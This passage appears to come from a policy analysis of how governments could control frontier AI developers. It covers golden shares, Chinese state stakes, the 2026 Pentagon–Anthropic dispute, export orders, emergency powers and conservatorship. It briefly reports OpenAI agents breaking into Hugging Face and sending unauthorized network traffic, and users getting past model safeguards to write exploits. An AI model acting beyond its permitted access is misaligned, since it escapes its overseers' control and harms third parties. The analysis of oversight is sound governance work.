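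Belgium kept its golden shares in two gas companies, Distrigaz and the pipeline operator SNTC. A minister could oppose the sale of pipelines and other strategic assets, and could annul management decisions about those assets that threatened the country's energy policy. The companies didn't need approval in advance. The minister had to object within a strict deadline and give written reasons, and a court could review the objection. Belgium won its case because the veto was limited in these ways.

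Britain lost a similar case in 2003 over the airport operator BAA. Britain argued that its golden share was ordinary company law, since any company can write unusual rules into its articles. The Court rejected this argument because the state had put the rules there when it privatized BAA. A European government that wanted a golden share in the French developer Mistral would probably have to follow the Belgian model.

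The U.S. Steel list would have trouble passing this test. Some items are precise, such as the dates for each plant and the 85% price floor, but the list sets no grounds on which the president may refuse consent. American law has no equivalent of the EU's rule, so Congress would have to write these protections into a statute.

A state can also veto takeovers without holding a share. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. A deal that goes ahead without approval is void. The law covers every company in these fields, including those founded after it passed, but it doesn't control how a company behaves under its present owners.

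### China's 1% shares

China's version of the golden share gives the state a role in running the business as well as a veto. The Communist Party proposed "special management shares" for state-owned media companies in 2013, and the state later extended them to private technology companies. A state fund or company usually buys about 1% of a subsidiary. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes these stakes as giving the state vetoes over the direction of investment and the appointment of executives, often with access to the board. A fund controlled by China's internet regulator holds such stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.

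Weibo, the Chinese social network, has disclosed the terms of its arrangement to American investors. The state investor bought 1% of its main operating subsidiary in 2020. It can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. ByteDance, which created TikTok, sold 1% of a Beijing subsidiary to state entities in 2021, and a government official joined that subsidiary's three-member board.

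The effect of these shares on what companies do is uncertain. Cheng and Lim studied the 15 companies that the Chinese government named as national champions in AI. State ownership averaged 6.17%, and ten of the 15 had none. These figures mostly cover parent companies, so a 1% stake in a subsidiary doesn't appear in them, and Tencent and Alibaba Cloud count as having no state equity.

The state-owned China Mobile group held about 12% of the speech recognition company iFlytek in 2021, and it nominates a member of the board committee that advises on strategy and research priorities. The chairman of a state investment company sits on a similar committee at the insurer Ping An, which reported adopting all of the committee members' suggestions. Neither arrangement is a golden share. Ping An's report is also weak evidence of state influence, because it doesn't identify which suggestions came from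 the state's director or show whether managers would have done the same anyway.

Cheng and Lim argue that companies anticipate what the state wants and adjust their research, expansion and use of data without waiting for an instruction. This is plausible, but they set out to describe how the arrangements work, not to measure their effects. Measuring the effects would be difficult because companies without state shareholders are also under heavy political influence. Cheng and Lim cite an earlier study of China's 100 largest private companies, in which all but five of the founders or controlling owners had formal ties to the party or the state. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group without using a golden share, two days before trading was due to begin.

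A Chinese company therefore has reason to listen to a 1% state shareholder even on matters the veto doesn't cover. The wording of the veto would matter more for an American AI company, which could more easily take the government to court. The Chinese shares still show how state control could spread, because a government director who has a say over what a social network publishes could easily be given a say over a chatbot's answers.

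### A draft list for an AI developer

A golden share in an AI developer could cover five decisions. The time limits below are suggestions, based on the assumption that the government has staff who can judge these decisions.

| Decision needing consent | Clear when it applies? | Time to answer | Likeliest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the company's legal home, headquarters or largest training runs abroad | Mostly | 60 days | Trapping a company that the government has treated badly |
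| Giving an outsider a usable copy of the weights | Yes, with a list of approved hosts | 30 days | Favoring one cloud provider or blocking all open models |
| A change of control | Yes, if it covers special shares | 90 days | Choosing the buyer |
| Weakening the safety framework | Only for named tests and limits | 14 days | Demanding unrelated changes |
| Releasing a model above a danger threshold, or using it internally | Only if an outsider can repeat the test | 14 days | Holding back a company the president dislikes |

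**Moving abroad.** A change of legal home is easy to recognize, but a shift of training abroad is harder to identify because developers rent data centers in several countries. A company could keep its Californian headquarters and train its best model in the Gulf. The clause should therefore explicitly cover foreign training runs above a set amount of computing power. It shouldn't stop a company from moving between American states, as SpaceX did.

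**Selling the weights.** Developers already put their weights on computers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a ban on every transfer would stop them from serving customers. Exempting approved hosts would solve this. The clause would also cover free publication, which is the hardest transfer to undo because it gives everyone a copy. For a company whose strategy is to publish its weights, this item could be the most burdensome on the list.

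**Change of control.** Mergers take months, so a veto over them would add little delay, but control is hard to define. At Anthropic, new people could take over the founders' company, and with it most of the general vote, without buying any publicly traded stock. At OpenAI, control would change if the Foundation gave up its special shares. A golden share would provide a veto over changes of control, which California's attorney general lacks. It would also let a president favor a friendly buyer, and an unwelcome bidder might offer political favors to get consent.

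**Weakening the safety framework.** Companies rarely describe a change as a weakening, and a new version might replace an old cyber test with a better one but also raise the limit. If every change needed consent, the company would have to wait for permission even to tighten its rules. The veto should therefore cover only specific acts, such as dropping a named test or raising a named limit. Even this narrower veto would give the company a reason to promise less at the start, because it would need permission to loosen a promise later. The government would have to insist on a decent framework before it took the share.

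The veto over **release above a threshold** matters most for safety and is the easiest to abuse. If each of the five developers finished a major model above the threshold every two months, the government would face 30 decisions a year, each worth a great deal of money to the company and its competitors. An official could delay a model for two weeks just by asking for more data. The veto also has to cover internal use, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still in internal tests.

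The list also has to specify what happens if the government doesn't answer. For a merger or a move, silence should count as consent, as it did in Belgium. A mistaken release of a dangerous model may be impossible to reverse, so the company could instead wait out the 14 days, after which the government would have to persuade a judge to extend the delay. An agency, rather than a named president, should hold the share, and it should have to give written reasons tied to the test result. A president could still pressure the agency, but a judge could check whether the stated reason was related to the test.

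### Why a veto can't make a company invest in safety

A state veto applies only to a list of decisions that need the state's approval. A company can neglect safety research without making any of those decisions, for example by leaving a testing team short of staff for two years.

The U.S. Steel agreement partly solves this problem by combining a promise with a veto. Nippon Steel promised the $11 billion in the security agreement, and the charter prevents U.S. Steel from cutting or delaying the investments without the government's consent. The union had to obtain its own promise, and in November 2026 it reached a tentative contract that includes $4.5 billion of investment at the sites where it represents workers, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). The golden share may have helped the union in those talks, but the veto alone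 didn't commit the company to spending that money at those sites.

An AI developer could similarly promise a share of its computing power to safety research and need the government's consent to reduce it. But it is harder to check whether a company is supporting a research program than whether it is running a steel furnace. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. A golden share might not have helped, because OpenAI never had to announce a cut. The government would have needed regular figures on how much computing power the team received, and a penalty for falling short.

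## Procurement, export and emergency powers

A golden share needs the company's agreement or a new statute. The federal government can press an AI company to change its policies without either, because it buys AI models, licenses exports and can demand goods and information for national defense. Congress didn't design these powers to govern AI companies, but in 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened to use all of them against Anthropic.

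### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy that Anthropic's customers accept was looser for the military than for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how those two prohibitions led to a ban.

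In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as essential to it.

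Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon soon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

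Anthropic had much more to lose from the ban on contractors than from losing its own agreement. It presented evidence that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. By then, several law firms had suggested that defense contractors reconsider working with the company, so Hegseth's announcement created pressure even without a legal basis.

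### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
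| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Status in late November 2026 | Set aside | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the 2011 law covers covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. She also concluded that the security rationale was a pretext. The Pentagon's four-page risk memo was dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy AI elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's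 Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

### A developer's influence over its own model

Both cases raised the question of how much control Anthropic keeps over Claude after delivery. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't see the military's requests, or alter or switch off a model already in use. To change Claude's behavior, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. In the California case, it later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version.

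The D.C. Circuit majority found Anthropic's influence over future versions of Claude sufficient. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean only skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant.

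This reasoning could apply to any developer, since all developers decide during training which requests a model should refuse. A company that trained its model to refuse a lawful military task might count as a supply-chain risk even if it told the Pentagon beforehand. Its safety staff would then have to consider how the Pentagon might react to a new safeguard. The company could still sell the model to everyone else, though, because the ruling concerns only what the Pentagon and its contractors put into the department's systems.

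Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" has a narrower meaning in a list that begins with sabotage, and covers only deceptive acts meant to subvert a system. She predicted that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism, though CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

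The Pentagon's best argument is the practical one Thayer (2026) makes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that commanders face uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to apply a law against sabotage to a company that stated its terms openly, so Henderson's reading seems better.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open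 in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The export order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving foreign nationals, including employees working in the United States, access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Users who got past the safeguards could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it turned both models off for all customers.

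On June 26 the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the order's restrictions on Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole order on June 30, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and that OpenAI agreed.

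For two weeks the order restricted who inside Anthropic could work with its best models. None of the three state AI laws gives officials that power. But the order's legal basis was doubtful. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had advised companies that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department couldn't yet restrict it.

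The department also cited a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, to justify an order covering foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can decide such a case.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

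Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law, so no court has decided whether it could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. The Act's main tool is the priority order, which lets the government require a company to accept a contract for national defense and fill it before other customers' orders. In 2020 Trump used the Act to order ventilators from General Motors, but the company was already preparing to make them, so the order didn't test what the government can force a company to do under the Act.

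The Commerce Department's regulations normally let a supplier refuse a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's usual terms of sale or orders an item the supplier doesn't provide. Claude's two military limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so dropping them would not have required a new product. That helps the Pentagon's argument. Anthropic could have replied that the limits had always been part of its terms for the military. The Commerce Department can override these grounds for refusal, and a court would then have to decide whether the statute lets the department dictate a supplier's terms.

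If the Pentagon wanted a model trained to refuse fewer requests, its argument would be weaker, because Anthropic would have to make something it doesn't sell. The Act has no provision on redesigning a product to remove its safeguards. It also doesn't let the president rewrite a safety framework, choose a head of safety or forbid a release.

The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. A president might try to reserve data centers for defense work, leaving less computing power for a company's next training run. That would be an indirect and legally risky way to slow AI development. To control the general civilian supply of a material, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the defense need can't be met another way.

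The Defense Production Act's power to demand information suits AI safety better. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials can learn about a dangerous model from such reports, but the Act doesn't require the company to do anything about the danger.

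A less familiar part of the Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. AI developers that were each willing to delay a release if the others did might be able to use such an agreement too.

### Pressure to loosen and pressure to tighten

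In February 2026 the government penalized Anthropic for keeping limits on its model. In June it restricted two of Anthropic's models because their safeguards seemed too weak. Between those two actions, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos while the government was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court. A company with a good safety policy could still have got into trouble if it didn't know what officials wanted at the time.

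Anthropic kept its two limits, but the government could reward a competitor instead. In January Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI allow any lawful use, which gave every supplier a commercial reason to offer fewer restrictions. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a safety layer, which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

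Agencies could instead use their purchases to encourage caution, by buying only from developers that pass an outside safety audit. If they published this condition in advance, it would apply to every supplier equally and be far more predictable than a sudden ban. The effect would probably be modest, because a contract of $100 million a year matters little to companies that raise tens of billions of dollars.

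The state can use emergency powers quickly, which makes them attractive when a model poses an immediate danger. The export order took effect immediately, while California's attorney general took about a year and a half to investigate OpenAI and negotiate its new structure. But courts review such orders slowly and with considerable deference. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude would have passed in early September, three weeks before the court ruled.

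The export order would have been even harder to challenge. Lin set aside the Pentagon's designation partly under the law that lets judges strike down arbitrary agency actions, but Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law. A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it can't win just by showing that the order was badly reasoned. When a company agrees to an informal request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, a court may have nothing to review.

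Courts stopped the most extreme measures. Judge Lin blocked the government-wide ban in March 2026, within weeks of Anthropic's lawsuit, and later ruled it unlawful. But Anthropic could afford to fight two cases at once, and a smaller developer might have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### Why the president can't simply seize a company

All these measures leave a company's directors in place. A president who wanted to replace them would face the limit the Supreme Court set in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents kept running the mills under government direction.

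The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the president seize companies in labor disputes and had decided against it. In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson explained that a president has the most power when acting with Congress's approval and the least when acting against its wishes.

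A president therefore couldn't declare an AI emergency and put officials in charge of OpenAI. A few statutes allow seizures, but they are narrow. One from 1948 lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for articles or materials meant exclusively for the armed forces. A general-purpose AI model sold to millions of civilians probably wouldn't qualify, and the law has no provision for stopping a company from releasing a product.

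*Youngstown* gives much less protection against a president who stops buying from a company. Anthropic relied on it to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using Claude. Judge Lin rejected that argument because Anthropic hadn't shown that the order exceeded the president's own constitutional powers, but she ruled against the ban on other grounds.

### How a conservator takes over a board

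Congress has allowed the government to take complete control of financial companies. In a conservatorship, the government controls a company but leaves its shares with their owners, whereas in a nationalisation it takes ownership too. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) becomes a bank's conservator, the law transfers to it all the powers of the bank's directors, officers and shareholders, so it can act without winning a board vote. The FDIC gets the same powers when it acts as a receiver, closing a failed bank and selling or winding up its business.

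These takeovers can happen over a weekend. California closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, and appointed the FDIC as receiver. By Monday the FDIC had moved the business to a new bank under its control and appointed a new chief executive, Tim Mayopoulos.

In July 2008 Congress created a similar power over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee a large share of American mortgages. Their new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, placed both in conservatorship that September with the consent of their boards. It replaced both chief executives and later appointed new boards, whose directors owe their duties to the conservator, not the shareholders. The Treasury provided money in return for preferred stock and the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock.

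Private shareholders kept their shares but lost control, and from 2012 nearly all the profits went to the Treasury. Both companies were still in conservatorship 18 years after it began. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' claim that the agency had exceeded its statutory powers. A company has 30 days to ask a court to end the conservatorship, but after that the law largely prevents judges from interfering with the conservator's decisions. In 2026 the government invoked this protection in the Anthropic case, so Lin's injunction doesn't cover the housing agency when it acts as conservator.

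The British government obtained a power of this kind over industry in one day. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Parliament passed a law that let ministers direct how steelmakers used their plants, and take control if a company refused. The government feared that British Steel's Chinese owner would let the Scunthorpe blast furnaces go cold, which would have made them very hard to restart. A legislature can evidently act quickly when the danger and the deadline are clear, but in an AI emergency both might be unclear.

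### What a conservatorship law for AI would need

Congress would need to write a new statute with a trigger based on safety, rather than just add AI companies to the banking law, because a company can be profitable and still be unable to control its models. Suitable triggers might be defying a lawful order to halt a training run, hiding a serious loss of control from regulators, or failing to secure stolen or escaping models. An outside evaluator should have to confirm the facts. Refusing a government contract should never be a trigger, or Hegseth could have threatened to take over Anthropic's board instead of blacklisting the company.

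The law would have to transfer every source of control and override state company law. The sources of control include the trust's power to choose four directors and the founders' special voting share at Anthropic, and the Foundation's power over the board at OpenAI. The law would also have to stop suppliers from canceling their contracts just because a conservator has been appointed, as banking law generally does for a bank's business partners. An AI conservator would need this protection for data center contracts, or the company might lose its computing power.

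A judge should review the takeover within days, and it should expire after perhaps 90 days unless the government proves that the danger continues. The law should limit the conservator to stopping dangerous work, securing the weights and restoring adequate controls. It should forbid the conservator to release new models, change how existing models answer political questions or give the military a version without safeguards. Otherwise a conservatorship would be the easiest way for a president to get what Anthropic refused to supply in February 2026.

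The government would also need experts ready to step in. A few people with control of the data centers could stop a training run, but perhaps only the company's own engineers could work out what had gone wrong, and the law couldn't force them to stay. OpenAI's staff nearly left together in November 2023 over the dismissal of one executive. The conservator should therefore be able to offer bonuses to the staff it needs, and should explain publicly on the first day why it took over.

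## Efficiency: rules from outside compared with votes inside

A regulator and a board can both block a dangerous model, but they tend to fail for different reasons. The regulator may not know which models to block. Directors may know, but they have to persuade colleagues who want something else. Economists have studied similar choices in insurance, farming and prisons, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

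### What it costs when owners disagree

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) asks why investors own most companies while farmers, customers or employees own others. Anyone who supplies a company or buys from it can either own it or rely on a contract with it. Contracts work badly when the company has a monopoly or knows things the other side can't check. Ownership has costs too, because owners must bear losses, supervise managers and agree with one another. The most efficient owners are the group whose ownership keeps the combined costs of contracts and ownership lowest.

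Hansmann finds that whether shared ownership works often depends on how easily the owners can agree. Owners spend time informing themselves, arguing and building coalitions, and may still decide badly. A majority vote can reflect what the typical owner wants even when a minority stands to lose far more, and whoever sets the agenda can tilt the result. Two or three partners with different interests can usually negotiate an agreement. When a firm has more owners than that, their interests are nearly always alike. Farm cooperatives typically sell a single crop, although selling several would spread their risk, and some leading law firms used to divide profits by age to avoid quarrels over pay.

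On this account, a board split between investors, employees and the public would be inefficient, as would a commission with five unranked goals like the one in Sanders's bill. A body with one purpose should be more efficient, even if the purpose isn't profit. Hansmann reports that companies controlled by nonprofit foundations made up half the value of the Danish stock exchange and seemed to perform as well as investor-controlled companies. This is mildly encouraging for OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust, though the Danish foundations typically exist to keep an established business going, not to slow it down.

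Regulation can also make a change of owner unnecessary. Until American states began to regulate life insurers' reserves in the mid-19th century, only insurers owned by their policyholders could sell whole-life policies, because customers feared that other owners would gamble with the premiums. Regulation worked because an insurer's investments and debts are fairly easy to measure. Similar rules to protect people who lend to ordinary companies mostly failed. By analogy, outside rules should work well for AI decisions that an outsider can measure, such as who gets a copy of the weights, and less well for matters that are harder to measure, such as whether a safety team is asking the right questions.

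Hansmann's theory covers only people who deal with the company. Someone hurt by a cyberattack that an AI model carried out may never have dealt with the company, and would then depend entirely on the law or on someone else's vote for protection.

### Why companies rarely share power voluntarily

Jensen and Meckling (1979), in *Rights and Production Functions*, made the classic objection to codetermination. They argued that once investors have paid for a factory, workers with power over the company can take much of the return as higher pay, or start "transforming the assets of the firm into consumption or personal assets" (quoted in Jäger and colleagues). Investors would foresee this and invest less, leaving everyone poorer. Jensen and Meckling added that if sharing control made companies more valuable, owners would do it without a law.

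The German studies found no such fall in investment when workers held a third of the seats. Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, also give a good answer to the argument about voluntary adoption, which is that giving workers power changes both the size of the gains and who gets them. For example, a company might earn 100, of which workers get 10. Giving workers some power raises earnings to 110 but lets them take 28, so the owners' part falls from 90 to 82 and the owners refuse. With still more power, earnings might fall back to 100 while the workers' part rises to 40, so workers would ask for too much power. Owners left to themselves give workers too little, and the best amount lies between what the two sides want.

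This result assumes that the two sides can't agree on a better arrangement and compensate whoever loses by it. That assumption is realistic for AI safety, because most of the people who would benefit from a cautious board have no connection to the company and can't pay its shareholders to accept one. The fact that such boards are rare is therefore poor evidence that they are inefficient.

However, German results may not apply to American companies. Dammann and Eidenmüller (2021), in *Codetermination*, argue that worker directors would bring fewer benefits and more drawbacks in the United States, partly because American companies can change where they are incorporated and rely more on stock markets. They also count reduced risk-taking as a drawback, since American companies specialize in radical innovation. At an AI developer, the reform would be partly meant to reduce risk-taking, but worker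 directors might also discourage useful risks.

### When the state can't write down what it wants

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should run a service itself instead of hiring a company. Since no contract can cover every situation, their answer depends on who should hold the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. They note that a regulation is an incomplete contract too.

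In their model, a prison manager can look for ways to improve quality and for savings that lower quality without breaking the contract, such as hiring cheaper guards. A private owner keeps the savings and ignores the damage, so he cuts costs too much. He also makes too few improvements, because he has to bargain with the government to be paid for them and gets only half their value. A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, so the government can refuse a harmful saving. But public managers earn at most half the value of their ideas, and less if they are easy to replace, so they have less reason to look for new ones.

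State control is therefore better when cost cutting does a lot of hidden damage and innovation matters little, while private control is better when innovation matters a lot and a contract can limit the damage. Hart and colleagues would leave weapons production to private companies, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform, but they would keep the armed forces public. A government can immediately dismiss a general who seems disloyal. If a private company held the nuclear weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which "might be too late."

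Innovation is very important in frontier AI, which favors private developers, but some of the dangers are as hard to specify in advance as a general's disloyalty. This suggests leaving research in private hands and giving the state residual control over a few matters, such as stopping an AI model that is out of control. The economic model behind this argument probably understates the need for such control, because it assumes that cutting costs never does more damage than the money it saves. Skipping a safety test might save a million dollars and lead to a billion dollars of damage.

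The basic model also assumes an honest government. When Hart and colleagues drop this assumption, they find that corruption weakens the case for private contractors, who can bribe officials for a contract, and that patronage weakens the case for state control. The pressure that kept U.S. Steel's Granite City plant open is close to what they mean by patronage.

### A release worth 100

A simple example helps compare these arguments. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 100 to the company. Half of all models are safe, with an expected harm to outsiders of 20, and half are risky, with an expected harm of 300. The net value to society is therefore 80 for a safe release and -200 for a risky one. A company that ignores outsiders releases everything, so the average net value per model is -60. Releasing only the safe half would raise the average to 40.

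A regulator that judges a fraction *a* of models correctly approves that fraction of the safe ones and 1 - *a* of the risky ones. The average result is 40*a* - 100(1 - *a*), or 140*a* - 100, which is 12 at *a* = 0.8. If the regulator is right less than about 71% of the time, the result is negative, and banning every release would be better.

Suppose that directors who care about outsiders hold the deciding vote and know which models are risky. A risky model does 300 of harm to outsiders and gains the company 100, so these directors block it if they give outside harm more than a third of the weight they give profit. They would block the safe models too only if they gave outside harm more than five times the weight of profit. The result is 40 minus *c*, the extra cost of sharing control, which includes slow decisions, quarrels and lost investment. The directors therefore do better than a regulator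 with 80% accuracy only if *c* is below 28, and better than one with 90% accuracy only if *c* is below 14.

| Who decides | Safe models released | Risky models released | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | All | All | -60 |
| A regulator that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 12 |
| A regulator that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 26 |
| Fully informed directors with the deciding vote | All | None | 40 - *c* |
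| The same directors, if managers hide half of the risks | All | Half | -10 - *c* |

A minority of directors with no veto leaves the result at -60, because the majority still releases everything. These directors can still help by informing the regulator. Each percentage point of regulator accuracy adds 1.4 to the result, so raising accuracy from 80% to 90% would add 14, even if the minority won no votes. The law would have to let them share confidential test results, and managers might respond by telling the whole board less.

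These results depend heavily on the assumed share of risky models. If only one model in ten were risky, a company that released everything would achieve 52 on average, and the regulator with 80% accuracy would raise this to just 53.6. That gain might not cover the regulator's costs and the paperwork, which was the expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley. Fully informed directors would achieve 72 - *c*. Strict approval of every release therefore makes sense only if dangerous models are common or could do very great harm.

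Nobody has measured *a* or *c* for AI. The studies of codetermination suggest that *c* is small when worker directors are in the minority, but such directors can't block a release on their own. There is much less evidence about directors who hold the deciding vote, though Hansmann's findings suggest that *c* would be large if they disagreed among themselves.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives several reasons to expect low accuracy from a government regulator. Officials tend to defer to companies that know more than they do, agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress has underfunded even the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, despite support from both parties. But Ball concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes hired capable people, so a poor regulator isn't inevitable.

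Ball would instead let developers choose among private certifiers that the government oversees. Certification would protect them from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. But liability also gives companies a reason to avoid harming outsiders. In the example, a company that expected to pay for more than a third of the harm would hold back risky models even without a regulator or new directors. Ball's proposal would remove some of that incentive and rely on the certifier's judgment instead.

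Liability still fails when the damage exceeds the company's worth. Suppose the expected harm of 300 is a 1% chance of damage worth 30,000, and the company is worth 5,000. It can pay no more than 5,000, so its expected bill is only 50 and it releases the model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 analysis of frontier AI, considers this problem and competition as reasons developers may take too little care.

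### Directors who depend on management

The assumption that directors are fully informed is the least realistic part of the example. If managers hide the danger of half the risky models, the directors approve those models and the result falls from 40 to -10 before subtracting *c*. Hiding the danger of 28% of the risky models is enough to eliminate the directors' advantage over a regulator with 80% accuracy.

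A board can miss a danger because warnings stop with management, as they did at Blue Bell, or because the staff who see the signs don't yet understand them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorized network traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A director who had seen the same traffic in May might have missed its significance too. An earlier audit might have solved this problem, but more board seats would not have.

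A regulator that relies on the company's own reports has the same weakness, so its accuracy also depends on access. Ball argues for regulating the company as a whole, including its research practices and internal use of models, instead of one model at a time. This would give a regulator some of the knowledge that makes inside directors attractive.

### A state that earns money from the release

Directors chosen by the state might give outside harm too little weight if the state profits from sales. A director who gives harm half the weight of profit would count the risky model's harm as 150 against a gain of 100, and so would block its release. But under Sanders's bill, about 60 of that 100 would go to the government in taxes and dividends. If the director counted that 60 twice because the president wants to spend it, the gain would become 160 and the director would approve the release.

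Government-owned utilities and hospitals have worse environmental records than private ones, which supports this worry. The regulator belongs to the same government, so it may face the same temptation. If it gives in, the public loses the protection of both the outside rules and the state's votes inside the company.

### Competitors at home and abroad

The example so far ignores competitors. Suppose instead that whenever one company holds back a risky model, a competitor releases an equally dangerous one with probability *q*, and that two such releases together do no more harm than one. Holding back still costs 100 but now prevents only 300(1 - *q*) of expected harm, so it stops being worthwhile once *q* exceeds two-thirds. A director who gives harm half the weight of profit would release the model once *q* exceeds one-third.

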